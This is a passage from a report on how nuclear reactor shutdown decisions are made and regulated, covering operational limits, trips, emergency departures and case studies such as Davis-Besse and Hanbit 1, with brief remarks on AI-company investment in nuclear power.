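A licensee would find it even harder to stay responsible for its vendor's work if the vendor also ran the reactor. A vendor might, for example, operate fifty identical reactors remotely from one control centre, while each customer holds the licence for its own. ONR expects a licensee to have day-to-day control of the work on its site and enough qualified staff of its own to supervise contractors. British licences also require the licensee to appoint the people who control any operation that may affect safety. A customer could appoint the vendor's staff, but they would still work for the vendor.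 If the customer wanted to stop its reactor and the vendor disagreed, the customer would have to give the order to the vendor's employees, who might be hundreds of miles away and would know the reactor better than the customer did.

The simplest remedy is for the vendor to hold all fifty licences and sell its customers only the electricity. The vendor would then have the knowledge, control and responsibility together, as INSAG wanted when it asked for "commensurate authority". But the vendor would be judging its own design, and it could lose the income from all fifty reactors if it found a serious fault that they shared.

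In Britain's defence sector, by contrast, a central body under contract to the Ministry of Defence acts as design authority for several licensed sites that work on submarine reactors and nuclear warheads, and the licensees have to "co-operate intelligently" with it. One organization can therefore hold the design knowledge while others hold the licences, but a specialist defence regulator oversees the central body directly. If a commercial fleet used this arrangement, a regulator would probably need similar powers over the vendor, because a customer with one reactor in a fleet of fifty could do little to make the vendor share bad news from the others.

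Some vendors may not be ready to become operators. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that the start-ups attracting the most investment have never operated a reactor. One is Oklo, which is backed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In January 2022 the NRC denied Oklo's licence application because the company had not supplied enough information for the review to proceed, despite several requests, audits and public meetings. Oklo has since joined a US Department of Energy programme whose pilot reactors do not need an NRC licence.

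### Investors who need the electricity

AI companies need power for their data centres, and some have invested in the nuclear companies that are meant to supply it. Guerra and Khlaaf warn that this may create conflicts of interest that weaken licensees' readiness to operate, including their organizational capability and safety culture. The worry is reasonable because an investor that is also the main customer benefits when a reactor starts early and loses as both an owner and a user of electricity when it stops.

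The evidence for it is thin so far. Guerra and Khlaaf do not identify a licensee that cut its staff or hurried its training to please an AI company. In the Oklo case, the NRC noticed that the applicant was unprepared, but nothing shows that its investors were the reason. Several of the deals they list, such as Microsoft's with Constellation Energy, are agreements to buy power, which normally give the buyer less influence than owning shares would.

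Regulators dealt with powerful owners long before AI companies took an interest in reactors. ONR expects a licensee to confirm that it is the controlling mind, that its parent company and owners will not interfere unduly, and that it will have enough money to meet its legal obligations. Checking these assurances takes time, and Guerra and Khlaaf have firmer evidence about the time available. In May 2025 a presidential order told the NRC to set an 18-month limit for final decisions on applications to build and operate new reactors of any type. That leaves the NRC less time to find out whether engineers at a start-up with a new design and no operating record could refuse an investor who wanted the reactor to keep running.

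## How the decision to shut down a reactor is made

Most reactor shutdowns follow from limits that the licensee and the regulator set years earlier, so staff only have to recognize that the plant has reached one. This puts engineers in a stronger position when they have to refuse an investor, because the decision is not really theirs. Judgement matters most in situations that nobody foresaw.

A reactor can come to a stop by five routes, listed here roughly from the fastest to the slowest:

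| Route | Who set the criterion | Who acts | How fast | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trip | Licensee and designers, in limits that the regulator reviews | Protection equipment | Seconds | Shift supervisor; regulator, if reporting rules apply |
| Manual trip | Licensee, in its procedures | Control room staff | Seconds, once they decide | Shift supervisor; regulator, if reporting rules apply |
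| Limiting condition not met | Licensee and designers, in limits that the regulator reviews | Control room staff | Hours or days | Plant managers; regulator, if reporting rules apply |
| Management decision under doubt | Nobody, beyond a general rule to seek a safe state | Shift supervisor or senior managers | Minutes to weeks | Regulator, if reporting rules apply |
| Regulator's order | Regulator, under the law and the licence | Licensee's staff | As the order specifies, sometimes after months of review | Licensee, which receives the order |

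### Limits in layers

A plant's operational limits and conditions are the approved limits within which it may run and the actions staff must take when it does not meet a limit. Americans call them technical specifications. The IAEA's *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* (2022), a guide for licensees and regulators, uses the example of an overheating reactor to explain how the limits relate to one another.

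Uranium fuel sits inside metal tubes, known as cladding, which keep radioactive material out of the cooling water. Cladding that overheats can fail, so its maximum temperature is one of the plant's safety limits. Staff monitor the temperature of the cooling water instead, and engineers work out in advance which water temperature corresponds to the cladding's limit. The IAEA's example is a graph without figures, so the temperatures in this table are invented:

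| Level | Cooling water | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the normal range | 320 °C | Staff or the control system hold the temperature below this |
| Alarm setting | 324 °C | An alarm tells staff to start bringing the temperature down |
| Limit for normal operation | 328 °C | The plant is outside its approved limits and staff must correct it |
| Safety system setting | 335 °C | Equipment trips the reactor |
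| Equivalent of the safety limit | 345 °C | Beyond this point, unacceptable damage to the fuel may occur |

Suppose a change in power pushes the water to 325 °C. The alarm sounds and staff bring the temperature back down. In a worse disturbance it reaches 330 °C, which breaches the limit for normal operation, but staff still regain control without a shutdown. If the control system malfunctions and the water reaches 335 °C, the equipment automatically shuts down the reactor. The temperature keeps rising for a few seconds until the shutdown takes effect, then falls. Only an accident more severe than the plant's designers planned for should take it past 345 °C.

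The gap between the trip setting and the safety limit allows for that delay. If the water can heat up by 2 degrees per second and the trip takes 3 seconds to work, the temperature will overshoot by 6 degrees. Allowing another 2 degrees for errors in the instruments, the setting has to be at least 8 degrees below the limit:

highest acceptable setting = safety limit − (rate of rise × delay) − instrument error = 345 − (2 × 3) − 2 = 337 °C

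A setting of 335 °C therefore leaves 2 degrees to spare. Engineers could choose a much lower setting, but the reactor would then trip during harmless fluctuations. The IAEA wants enough room between normal operation and the trip setting to avoid such trips.

The IAEA recommends setting safety limits cautiously, so that exceeding a single limit does not lead to unacceptable consequences. Staff should still shut the reactor down if one is exceeded, because several earlier protections must already have failed or been overwhelmed.

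### Automatic and manual trips

An automatic trip shuts down the reactor without anyone's agreement. The IAEA's list of typical trip settings includes the number of neutrons in the core, the pressure and flow of the cooling water, and the loss of electrical power. Some settings are based on how fast a reading is changing, so the equipment can act before the reading itself is alarming.

In the United States, the main rule on limits is section 50.36 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Technical specifications*. Where a variable has a safety limit, the automatic protection system must be set to correct the problem before the reactor exceeds that limit. A licensee that finds the system is not working properly must take appropriate action, which may include shutting down the reactor, and notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

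Under the IAEA's *Conduct of Operations at Nuclear Power Plants* (2022), the duties of control room staff include tripping the reactor if the automatic trip fails, or in other cases that the plant's procedures specify. At least one authorized reactor operator should be at the controls at all times. The operators work under a shift supervisor, who should have authority to resolve any problem that might affect safe operation. The supervisor also takes on the plant manager's responsibilities outside normal working hours, so someone at the plant has the authority to stop the reactor even at night.

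An operator seems to need the supervisor's permission for planned changes in power, but not to trip the reactor when something unexpected happens. The IAEA recommends that operators stop work and seek advice whenever they are uncertain, and that they change the reactor's power only with the supervisor's explicit permission. But it also recommends that staff facing unexpected or uncertain conditions be able to reduce power or trip the reactor "without fear of blame". The most natural reading is that permission applies to planned changes, since the IAEA discusses it alongside them and discusses blame alongside abnormal conditions. An operator should therefore consult the supervisor if there is time, but can otherwise trip the reactor and explain afterwards.

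American rules lead to a similar result less directly. Section 50.36 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires "the licensee" to shut down, without naming anyone inside the company. It leaves organization and procedure to the plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence. Section 50.54 bars the licensee from letting anyone but a licensed operator or senior operator handle the controls. These operators hold personal licences, which they cannot transfer under the Code's *Conditions of licenses*. So the law limits who may trip a reactor by hand to a small group of trained people, and the plant's procedures determine when one of them may do so alone.

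The IAEA only recommends that operators be able to shut down a reactor "without fear of blame", and a company can put this in its manual while its managers still show disapproval whenever production is lost. The IAEA tries to prevent this by also asking managers to show a "no blame" attitude to errors. It offers no evidence about how free operators actually feel to shut a reactor down.

An operator may also need to refuse a request for more power. Some reactors adjust their output to the needs of the electricity grid, which is called load following. Part 53 of the American rules is a new licensing framework, which is optional according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose* section. Its *Facility licensee requirements* section permits load following only if an operator, an automated control system or an automatic protection system can immediately refuse the grid's demands when they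 could threaten safe operation.

After a trip, staff have to keep the reactor cool, often before they know what went wrong. Older emergency procedures were organized by event, so staff first identified the accident, such as a broken steam pipe, and then followed the instructions for it. This works badly when two things break at once or when the procedures don't cover the accident. The IAEA prefers procedures organized by symptom, in which staff respond to readings that indicate whether the plant is still performing its essential safety functions, so they can protect the core without diagnosing the accident.

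### The shutdown clock

Many required shutdowns begin with nothing more dramatic than a failed test on a spare pump. A limiting condition for operation is the lowest level of equipment or performance that a plant needs in order to run safely. Under section 50.36, American specifications must contain one for each item that meets any of four criteria:

- instruments that detect a serious weakening of the cooling system's pressure boundary;
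- conditions that engineers assumed when they analysed possible accidents;
- equipment that the plant mainly relies on to limit such accidents;
- anything else that experience or a risk assessment has shown to be significant for public safety.

The licensee's legal duties depend on which kind of limit the plant breaches. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit, the licensee must shut it down, notify the NRC, find the cause, and wait for the NRC's authorization before running it again. If the plant does not meet a limiting condition, the licensee must either shut down the reactor or follow a remedy that the specifications permit until the condition is met. It must also notify the NRC if separate reporting rules require it.

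The permitted remedy is often a repair with a deadline. For example, many reactor buildings have a system that would spray water inside to reduce heat and pressure after an accident. An NRC notice on plants designed by Combustion Engineering gives 72 hours as the standard time to repair one faulty set of spray equipment, called a train.

Now suppose that on Monday at 2 p.m., while mechanics are still repairing one spray train, staff discover that the other is faulty too, and that the plant's specifications contain no remedy for losing both. A general rule then applies, Limiting Condition for Operation 3.0.3, which a draft from the TSTF, a task force of reactor owners' groups, reproduces. The plant must move to a condition in which it no longer needs the missing equipment, on this timetable:

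| Time | What staff must have done |
|---|---|
| Monday, 2 p.m. | Found the second fault, which starts the clock |
| Monday, 3 p.m. (1 hour) | Begun the steps towards shutdown |
| Monday, 9 p.m. (7 hours) | Reached Mode 3, in which the reactor is shut down but still hot |
| Later deadlines | Cooled the plant further, if it still needs the spray system |

If the mechanics restore one train at 6 p.m., the plant is back under the rule for a single faulty train, and staff can stop the shutdown. Otherwise the deadline stands. Neither the shift supervisor nor the chief executive can extend it, because it is part of the licence. The IAEA recommends that staff log when any such countdown starts and expires, and that plant managers receive information on limiting conditions every day. Several people would therefore have to make mistakes for a deadline to pass unnoticed.

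The time limit is in hours because the reactor is still working normally and only its reserves are missing. A sudden trip would itself disturb the plant when it is less able to cope. A reactor also still poses risks after it shuts down. Decay heat remains, and the IAEA notes that staff may have disabled most of the automatic protection signals, some systems may be out of service for maintenance, and fewer instruments may be available.

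A rough calculation shows how engineers can compare the two risks. Suppose that the chance of a serious accident is 1 in 100,000 per year with both spray trains working and 5 in 100,000 per year with only one. Running for 72 hours on one train then adds a risk of about 1 in 3 million. If shutting down and starting up again carries a risk of 1 in a million, repairing the train while the reactor runs is the safer choice for up to about nine days:

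break-even time = risk of stopping and restarting ÷ extra risk per year = (1 in 1,000,000) ÷ (4 in 100,000 per year) ≈ 9 days

These figures are made up. Because real figures are uncertain, the IAEA recommends that specifications allow less time than the risk calculation would justify.

### Who writes the limits and who approves them

A company usually writes the first draft of the limits that will bind it. The IAEA expects the licensee to develop them with the plant's designers well before operation begins, so that there is time for an independent assessment, which the licensee commissions. In the United States, a company applying for a licence must propose technical specifications derived from its safety analysis and summarize the reasons for them. The NRC can add others, and the specifications become part of the licence.

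Most American applicants start from the standard specifications that the NRC publishes for each main family of reactor designs. The revision for reactors designed by Westinghouse, the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021), drew on operating experience and on public meetings between NRC staff, licensees and groups of reactor owners. Owners can also propose changes. In a notice, the NRC (2007) asked for comments on one such proposal, which concerned the condition that plants built by Babcock & Wilcox must reach when they shut down for a short repair.

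This closeness has drawbacks. For the spray system, the NRC notice offered licensees a way to extend the 72-hour repair time to seven days, and NRC staff had written a model application and a model of the agency's own safety evaluation. This saves everyone from arguing the same technical point for each plant, but it also means the regulator helped write the request it would later judge. On the invented figures above, the extension would raise the added risk from about 1 in 3 million to about 1 in 1.3 million, which may well be acceptable. But a long series of changes, each reasonable in itself, could leave plants running with less equipment in reserve.

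A large advantage of settling limits in advance is that engineers can spend months arguing over whether 335 °C is too high, using calculations and with no immediate electricity sales at stake. During operation, staff only have to check whether the water has reached 335 °C. The IAEA recommends basing limits on values that staff can measure directly, wording each limit so that a breach is unmistakable, and keeping the written reasons available, for instance in the control room. The specifications should also state the minimum number of operators, so that running a shift short-staffed breaches a written limit instead of only prompting a complaint.

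Some room for argument remains, mostly over facts. Someone under pressure to keep the reactor running can always suggest that an instrument is wrong. The IAEA says staff should treat alarms as correct until other readings prove otherwise, and should assume that instruments are accurate unless they have evidence to the contrary. A manager might also argue that a noisy pump can still do its job. Tests with written pass criteria settle many of these disputes, but a pump can start to sound wrong a few days after passing its test.

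Shutdown limits cover only the dangers that somebody anticipated. Setting them requires engineers to know what to measure and roughly where harm begins, and both questions are far from settled for AI systems.

### Deciding when nobody is sure

For all other situations, the IAEA recommends a general rule. If staff do not understand the state of the plant, cannot tell whether it is within its limits, or see it behave unpredictably, they should bring it to a safe state without delay. The IAEA recommends including this rule in the operational limits. Operators can therefore act because they are uncertain, without having to prove that the plant is in danger. In most workplaces, whoever wants to interrupt production has to prove that it is necessary.

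The broader principle is conservative decision-making. Under the international requirements, the licensee must encourage staff to question what they see and to make "appropriate and conservative decisions". According to the IAEA, such decisions always maintain all levels of defence in depth, the successive layers of protection between the hazard and the public. In practice, anyone who wants to take equipment out of service or postpone a test or repair must first examine the effect on safety. The plant must still match its safety analysis and stay within its limits afterwards.

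For example, a maintenance manager might want to service one backup generator on Thursday, when the other is due for a test. Both jobs are routine, and there is no emergency. A conservative decision would be to reschedule one of them, because doing both on Thursday could leave the plant without backup power for an hour.

The conservative decision is sometimes to keep the reactor running. When time is too short for staff to understand what is happening, the IAEA recommends placing the plant in a "known safe condition". In this condition, power, temperature, pressure and flow are stable at the values prescribed for normal operation, and staff have full control of the core. A reactor running steadily at reduced power could meet that definition. The guide also warns against hasty decisions. An operator with a puzzling reading may do better to hold the plant steady for ten minutes than to shut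 it down immediately, if the protective layers are intact and nothing is getting worse.

This leaves much to judgement, and two competent supervisors could disagree about the same reading. The IAEA therefore wants a safety engineer or technical adviser on duty who oversees safety independently and can advise the supervisor. Doubts that emerge more slowly go to senior managers, for instance when the design authority concludes that a calculation from twenty years ago was wrong. The managers have no fixed deadline unless the error means that the plant no longer meets one of its limits. Commercial pressure can most influence these decisions because managers have the most freedom in making them.

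### Departing from the licence in an emergency

Limits written in advance can be wrong for a particular situation. Suppose a specification requires the plant to keep a certain amount of water in a tank, but during an accident this water is the quickest way to cool the fuel. Staff who followed the specification would let the fuel overheat.

American rules once left no way out of this. In proposing to change them, the NRC acknowledged that its regulations did not permit departures from a licence or its technical specifications under any circumstances, although emergencies could arise. The resulting exception is section 50.54(x), and Part 53 contains a counterpart in section 53.740(h). As the Code of Federal Regulations words the Part 53 version, the licensee may take reasonable action that departs from its licence if:

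- there is an emergency;
- the public's health and safety immediately need the action;
- no action within the licence that would protect the public as well, or at least adequately, is immediately apparent.

While the plant is in service, a senior operator must approve the departure before staff carry it out. At Part 53 plants that depend less on human action in an accident, a "generally licensed reactor operator" can approve it. Section 50.54(y) of the older rules has a similar safeguard, which the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* clarifies. In each case the law sets only a minimum rank, so a company can require approval from someone more senior if that person is available.

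The licensee can use the exception without the NRC's prior permission, so it has the "commensurate authority" that INSAG wanted it to have. But the conditions are narrow, and saving money, avoiding a blackout or keeping to a delivery contract would not qualify unless public health and safety were also at stake.

The exception covers both actions that keep a reactor running and actions that stop it, although staff would seldom need it to stop one, because a trip ordinarily breaks no condition of the licence. If a senior operator can approve breaking the licence to protect the public, it would be odd for the same person to need a superior's permission for an action the licence allows.

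Part 53 contains a second exception, for national security. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific terms and conditions of licenses*, a licensee may depart from its licence in an emergency that Congress or the president has established by law or order. The action must be immediately necessary for national security objectives that the national command authority has designated through the NRC, and there must be no immediately apparent way to meet them within the licence. The government could use this exception to let a reactor run outside its normal limits for a purpose other than its neighbours' safety. However, because the wording is "may", the section permits the company to depart from its licence but does not by itself compel it to.

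### When the regulator orders a stop or lets the plant run on

Every American operating licence is subject to the NRC's orders, under section 50.54 for existing plants and section 53.1502 for plants licensed under Part 53. The operators' personal licences carry the same condition. The NRC can therefore order a shutdown even if a plant is within all its written limits, though the licensee's staff still carry it out.

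A regulator's order to shut down is too slow for an emergency that develops in minutes, because the regulator has to learn of the problem, understand it and reach a decision. An operator may have seen the relevant reading an hour earlier. Such an order suits slower problems that the licensee has failed to correct or doesn't regard as problems. Under Part 53, for example, if the NRC finds that a plant's emergency preparations do not give reasonable assurance of protecting people, the licensee has four months to correct them. If they remain uncorrected, the NRC decides whether the plant must shut down or another penalty is appropriate.

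Even after the four months, the NRC does not have to order a shutdown. It will consider whether the licensee has shown that the deficiencies are not significant for that plant, whether temporary measures can make up for them, and whether there are "other compelling reasons for continued operation". Those reasons could include a region's dependence on the plant's electricity. The same section lets the NRC act at any other time, so it does not have to wait four months if a plant is dangerous now.

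If a licensee requests it, the NRC can also issue a notice of enforcement discretion, which means it temporarily won't enforce a technical specification that would otherwise force a shutdown. The reason for this procedure follows from the calculation about repair times. If mechanics need two more hours to finish a repair and the deadline is in one, a full shutdown and restart may add more risk than running for those two hours.

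Discretion weakens the main advantage of limits set in advance, because it reopens the argument under time pressure and with money at stake. But the shutdown goes ahead unless the regulator agrees to a request to keep running, so the reactor stops if the regulator delays or doesn't reply. The regulator also loses no income when the reactor stops. A licensee that came to expect approval could still let repairs run close to their deadlines. The number of requests from each plant, and how often the NRC refused them, would be a reasonable test of whether this happens.

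A notice of enforcement discretion removes the threat of a penalty but leaves the licensee responsible for safety. A shift supervisor who has doubts can still shut the reactor down.

### Permission to restart

Restarting a reactor takes more people than stopping it. Under the international requirements quoted in the IAEA's guide, the licensee must state in writing who has authority to restart after an unplanned shutdown. It must also investigate the cause, repair and test anything damaged, and confirm that the safety functions still work.

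The IAEA also calls for an independent check before restart. A senior operations manager, a shift safety engineer or a shift technical adviser should verify that the plant is safe and that staff have identified the cause of the trip. The shift supervisor, who can stop the reactor on a suspicion, assists with this check but should never have authority to restart the reactor without it.

Requiring more people for a restart than for a shutdown also protects whoever ordered the shutdown. An operator who trips the reactor may face an annoyed supervisor who is sure the alarm was false. If that supervisor could restart the reactor alone, the operator's decision might be reversed within twenty minutes. Because someone else has to establish the cause first, the reactor stays shut down long enough for the company to find out whether the operator was right.

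How independent the check before a restart is depends on why the reactor was shut down. After an ordinary trip, the people the IAEA names for the task normally all work for the licensee, which has a financial interest in restarting. Even after a reactor has exceeded a safety limit, the IAEA recommends only an evaluation and an approval under the plant's own procedures. Section 50.36 is stricter and requires the NRC's authorization in that case. It does not require authorization after an unmet limiting condition, so an American licensee can generally decide on its own to restart the reactor once the spray pumps work again.

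## Cases in which a reactor was stopped late or control was disputed

American technical specifications forbid any leak through the reactor vessel or the other parts that hold its cooling water under pressure. A licensee that finds such a leak must shut the reactor down within 36 hours. At Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, cooling water leaked through the lid of the vessel and corroded the steel for at least four years. The 36-hour limit never took effect because nobody had confirmed the leak.

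Written limits work only if somebody notices that the plant has reached one and knows what to do next. At Davis-Besse and several other plants, everyone agreed which company was responsible, yet the reactor was stopped late. At Fukushima and Zaporizhzhia, people also disagreed about who was in charge.

### Davis-Besse and the unsent order

The lid, or reactor vessel head, was an 80-ton cap of carbon steel six inches thick. Control rods passed through it in 69 tubes called nozzles. The cooling water beneath contained boric acid, which helps control the reaction but can corrode carbon steel. In spring 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several of its nozzles, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. If a crack went all the way around, the pressure could blow the nozzle out of the lid and let the cooling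 water escape.

In August 2001 the NRC identified twelve reactors whose nozzles already had cracks or seemed most likely to develop them. It asked their operators to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. The inspection required a shutdown. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, the licensee of Davis-Besse, replied that it would wait for the plant's refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. By mid-November inspections had found cracks in all six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer, and the NRC told FirstEnergy there was "a more than reasonable likelihood" that Davis-Besse had them too.

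FirstEnergy could have stopped the reactor on any day that autumn. The NRC could have ordered it to, but its staff believed that an order based on the ban on leaks required proof of a leak, which they could get only by inspecting a reactor that had already stopped. GAO called this a Catch-22. The staff drafted an order on the different ground that a potentially hazardous condition might exist. In *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), the NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, reconstructed what happened to it:

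| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2001 | The director of the NRC's reactor office sends the draft order to the agency's most senior staff official |
| 21 November | The official sends it to the commissioners and says staff intend to issue it after at least five working days |
| 27 November | An NRC manager tells FirstEnergy's president about the order and asks what the company could offer to avert it |
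| 28 November | FirstEnergy offers to shut down by 16 February; NRC staff discuss the offer and vote |
| 29 November | The director concludes that the reactor can run until then |
| 16 February 2002 | The reactor shuts down |

Between 12 and 16 people attended the staff meeting on 28 November, and they voted twice. In the first vote, three people favored issuing the order over accepting FirstEnergy's offer. The manager who had called the meeting then asked whether anyone thought a nozzle would blow out, or anything else serious would happen, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely. The three dissenters later told the director that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection. When the Inspector General asked for a record of the meeting, the staff could not produce one, or even a list of attendees.

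The draft order rested on the NRC's lack of assurance that the reactor was safe, whereas the second vote was about whether an accident was likely. This change mattered because someone can lack assurance and still think an accident unlikely, so the three dissenters could vote with the majority without changing their minds. The second question also put the burden of proof on those who wanted to stop the reactor. The IAEA's rule that control room staff who do not understand the state of a plant should bring it to a safe state puts that burden on those who want to keep it running.

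The deadline made the order harder to defend. NRC staff had picked 31 December because it gave operators five months to plan a shutdown and share scarce inspection equipment. When the commissioners' assistants asked why the reactor would be safe on 31 December and unsafe a few days later, the staff had no satisfactory answer, and they would have had the same trouble with any other date. The seven hours that American specifications allow for reaching a hot shutdown are no easier to justify precisely, but a licensee accepts them in its licence long before it has to use them. The NRC had only requested an inspection by 31 December, so the date was still open to negotiation.

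FirstEnergy also offered to lower the cooling water temperature from 605 to 598 °F, give its staff more training, limit maintenance on safety equipment and dedicate an operator to starting emergency cooling by hand. One NRC official regarded the measures as "window dressing", because a small drop in temperature over seven weeks would hardly slow a crack. NRC staff gave more weight to the dedicated operator, but learned after approving the delay that this person would have other duties.

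The NRC had a numerical estimate of the risk too. It put the chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of cooling water at about 1 in 50 per year, and used FirstEnergy's figure of about 1 in 370 for the chance that such an accident would damage the core:

1/50 × 1/370 ≈ 1/18,500 per year

Spread evenly over the year, this gives a chance of roughly 1 in 140,000 for the 47 days between the two dates. GAO reported that the annual figure exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted, and GAO's consultants thought the estimate was so uncertain that its value was questionable. In a letter, the NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft report lacked "a balanced perspective". The calculation was for a broken nozzle and did not cover the danger that inspectors were about to find.

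The cracks were within the range that NRC staff had predicted. Beside one nozzle, however, leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through all six inches of steel. Only the vessel's stainless-steel lining, about a third of an inch thick, was holding the water in. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge. The NRC later estimated, with large uncertainties, that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months. The reactor was stopped in time, but because of concern about cracks rather than the hole, which was the more urgent danger.

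### Four years of missed signs

The seven weeks that FirstEnergy gained were a small part of the delay. From 1998, boric acid was collecting throughout the reactor building. Staff had seldom needed to clean the building's air coolers before then, but they cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and the job became routine maintenance. The radiation monitors' filters, which normally lasted a month, clogged hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002, partly with rust.

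Unexplained leakage rose as well, from about 0.06 gallons per minute to between 0.15 and 0.25. The limit was 1 gallon per minute, so neither the company nor the regulator saw a reason to stop the reactor. The NRC had set that limit in 1973, using the best measuring technology of the time. FirstEnergy later calculated that the leak that caused the hole was probably only 0.025 gallons per minute, one fortieth of the limit. A limit that is set too high can be worse than none, because staff can cite it as evidence that nothing is wrong.

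The NRC's inspectors at the plant knew about most of these signs but did not understand what they meant. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he showed one of them a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember the report, but said he would not have considered the condition significant at the time and would have assumed that the company would deal with it. The agency rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less often. Each organization had some grounds for relying on the other, since the company was within the regulator's limit and had a good record.

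The restart schedule had limited how much acid FirstEnergy's workers could remove from the lid during refuelling. Mainly because of the cost, the company had also put off for more than a decade a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect. Nobody doubted during those years that FirstEnergy was responsible for the lid.

### Who investigators blamed for Davis-Besse

The Inspector General found that the NRC had based its decision "in large part" on a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and that the agency seemed to have informally required absolute proof before it would shut down a plant. Nine days later the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, replied for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003). He accepted part of one of the five findings and called the others "unjustified,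 unfair, and misleading". He pointed out that the NRC's original request had allowed a later date if the licensee could justify it, and that the staff had predicted the cracks correctly. The staff had not known about the corrosion, so he considered it unfair to judge their decision by it.

The two sides disagreed about whether the NRC meant to issue the order. The director of the reactor office told the Inspector General that he never intended to, because he lacked a regulatory basis. According to Meserve, no senior colleague remembered the director raising such doubts, and the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the Inspector General on the question of money. The written reasons that the NRC sent FirstEnergy a year after the decision did not fully explain it.

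GAO blamed the NRC's process for deciding whether to shut down a plant. The NRC had no guidance for such decisions, so staff used its guidance on amending licences, which lists five safety principles but does not explain how to weigh them. In September 2001 the staff thought that Davis-Besse met only one of the five, compliance with inspection requirements. In November, when they let the reactor keep running, they again counted only one as definitely met, but this time it was the principle that any increase in risk should be small. GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC refused, saying its existing guidance was enough.

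Meserve was right that the staff could not have weighed corrosion they did not know about. But he also relied on FirstEnergy's justification, which was later discredited. In January 2006 the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) announced an agreement that spared the company prosecution. FirstEnergy admitted the government could prove that its employees had knowingly made false representations to persuade the NRC that the plant was safe to run past 31 December. The company had argued in five letters that its earlier inspections were adequate. Prosecutors alleged that these letters described inspections of areas that engineers could not have inspected. The NRC (2006) said in a statement that the case centred on the licensee's failure to provide complete information, and noted its own fine of $5.45 million, the largest in the agency's history.

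A regulator's power to stop a plant is a weaker safeguard when the regulator depends on the licensee for information. FirstEnergy was responsible for the reactor, but it wanted to keep the reactor running and was not candid with the NRC about the evidence it held on the reactor's condition. The NRC could have inspected the lid itself only after a shutdown.

The draft order still moved the shutdown forward by about six weeks. For almost three months, FirstEnergy had defended a shutdown date at the end of March, but it formally offered 16 February the day after it learned that the order had reached the commissioners.

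### Salem, Millstone and Cooper

GAO had heard about the lack of guidance seven years earlier, when current and former NRC inspectors told its auditors that they found it hard to judge whether a plant was safe and that the agency's shutdown guidance did not cover some situations. GAO's *Preventing Problem Plants Requires More Effective NRC Action* (1997) examined Salem in New Jersey, Millstone in Connecticut and Cooper in Nebraska, three plants that had run for years with known faults.

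At Salem the NRC listed 43 deficiencies that the licensee had to address before restarting, and all but five had been present while the plant was running. One had been on the NRC's follow-up list since 1989 and had appeared in three inspection reports. The licensee's own list of jobs to finish before restarting had about 31,000 items. Millstone had a growing backlog of safety concerns, and an NRC team found that its managers had marked unfinished repairs as complete. An NRC audit described Cooper's managers as "living with problems, not fixing them", and some of the plant's problems dated back to its first start-up in 1974.

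The licensees and the NRC could all have acted earlier. The licensees shut down Cooper in 1994 and Salem and Millstone by early 1997. The NRC forced them to correct the faults only after the shutdowns, and it did not let any of the plants restart without its approval. The shutdowns were voluntary in that no order compelled them, but the owners of Salem and Millstone had little choice because their plants had violated NRC regulations.

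GAO blamed the licensees for failing to fix faults promptly and the NRC for tolerating this. The NRC believed that plants had enough backup systems to stay safe with some of them out of order, and it accepted managers' promises to make repairs. It added Salem to its "Watch List" of plants that needed closer attention only after the plant had stopped, and it never added Cooper. GAO did not judge whether the three plants were unsafe, and it noted that the industry's overall performance was good and improving.

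The NRC's leniency was consistent with how rarely it used its strongest power, the shutdown order. By 2004 it had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in its 28-year history, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where it discovered in 1987 that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. This could mean that licensees nearly always stop before the regulator has to insist, or that the regulator waits too long. The count alone cannot show which, and it omits the Davis-Besse affair because the NRC did not order a shutdown there.

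### Hanbit 1

At Davis-Besse and Cooper, the faults built up slowly, and reasonable people could differ about when they became serious. Hanbit 1 in South Korea, however, exceeded a clear limit on 10 May 2019. The reactor was running at very low power while staff measured how strongly its control rods slowed the reaction. The technical specifications set a limit of 5 percent of full power for this test and required an immediate shutdown if the reactor exceeded it.

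The event report *Auxiliary feedwater system actuation and manual reactor trip*, archived by Laka, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear power, describes how an operator moved a control rod out of step with the others. While staff were investigating, another part of the rod system stuck. Someone then carelessly withdrew a whole group of rods, and at about 10:30 a.m. power rose sharply to 18.06 percent.

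The control room staff could have tripped the reactor at once. The operator noticed that something was wrong and immediately pushed the rods back in by hand, which brought the power down to zero. The specifications also required staff to open the trip breaker, but nobody did so until about 11 hours later, when staff shut the reactor down for inspection. Nuclear Engineering International reports in *Serious nuclear safety violation under investigation in South Korea* that the Korean regulator put the delay at almost 12 hours.

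Either figure overstates the danger, because the power surge ended quickly. According to the event report, it did not harm the plant's safety, expose workers or release radioactive material. Even so, the operator relied on the same rod controls that had just caused the trouble. A trip cuts the power to the rod drives and lets the rods fall, so it depends on much less of that machinery.

Investigators blamed a misunderstanding of how to move the rods, poor control of the repair work, and staff's inadequate knowledge of what the specifications required during the test. The new shift had also skipped the pre-job meeting. The regulator's early inquiries indicated that someone without a licence had handled the control rods. The regulator suspended operation and sent special judicial police to investigate, a first since South Korea's commercial nuclear power began in 1978, according to NucNet.

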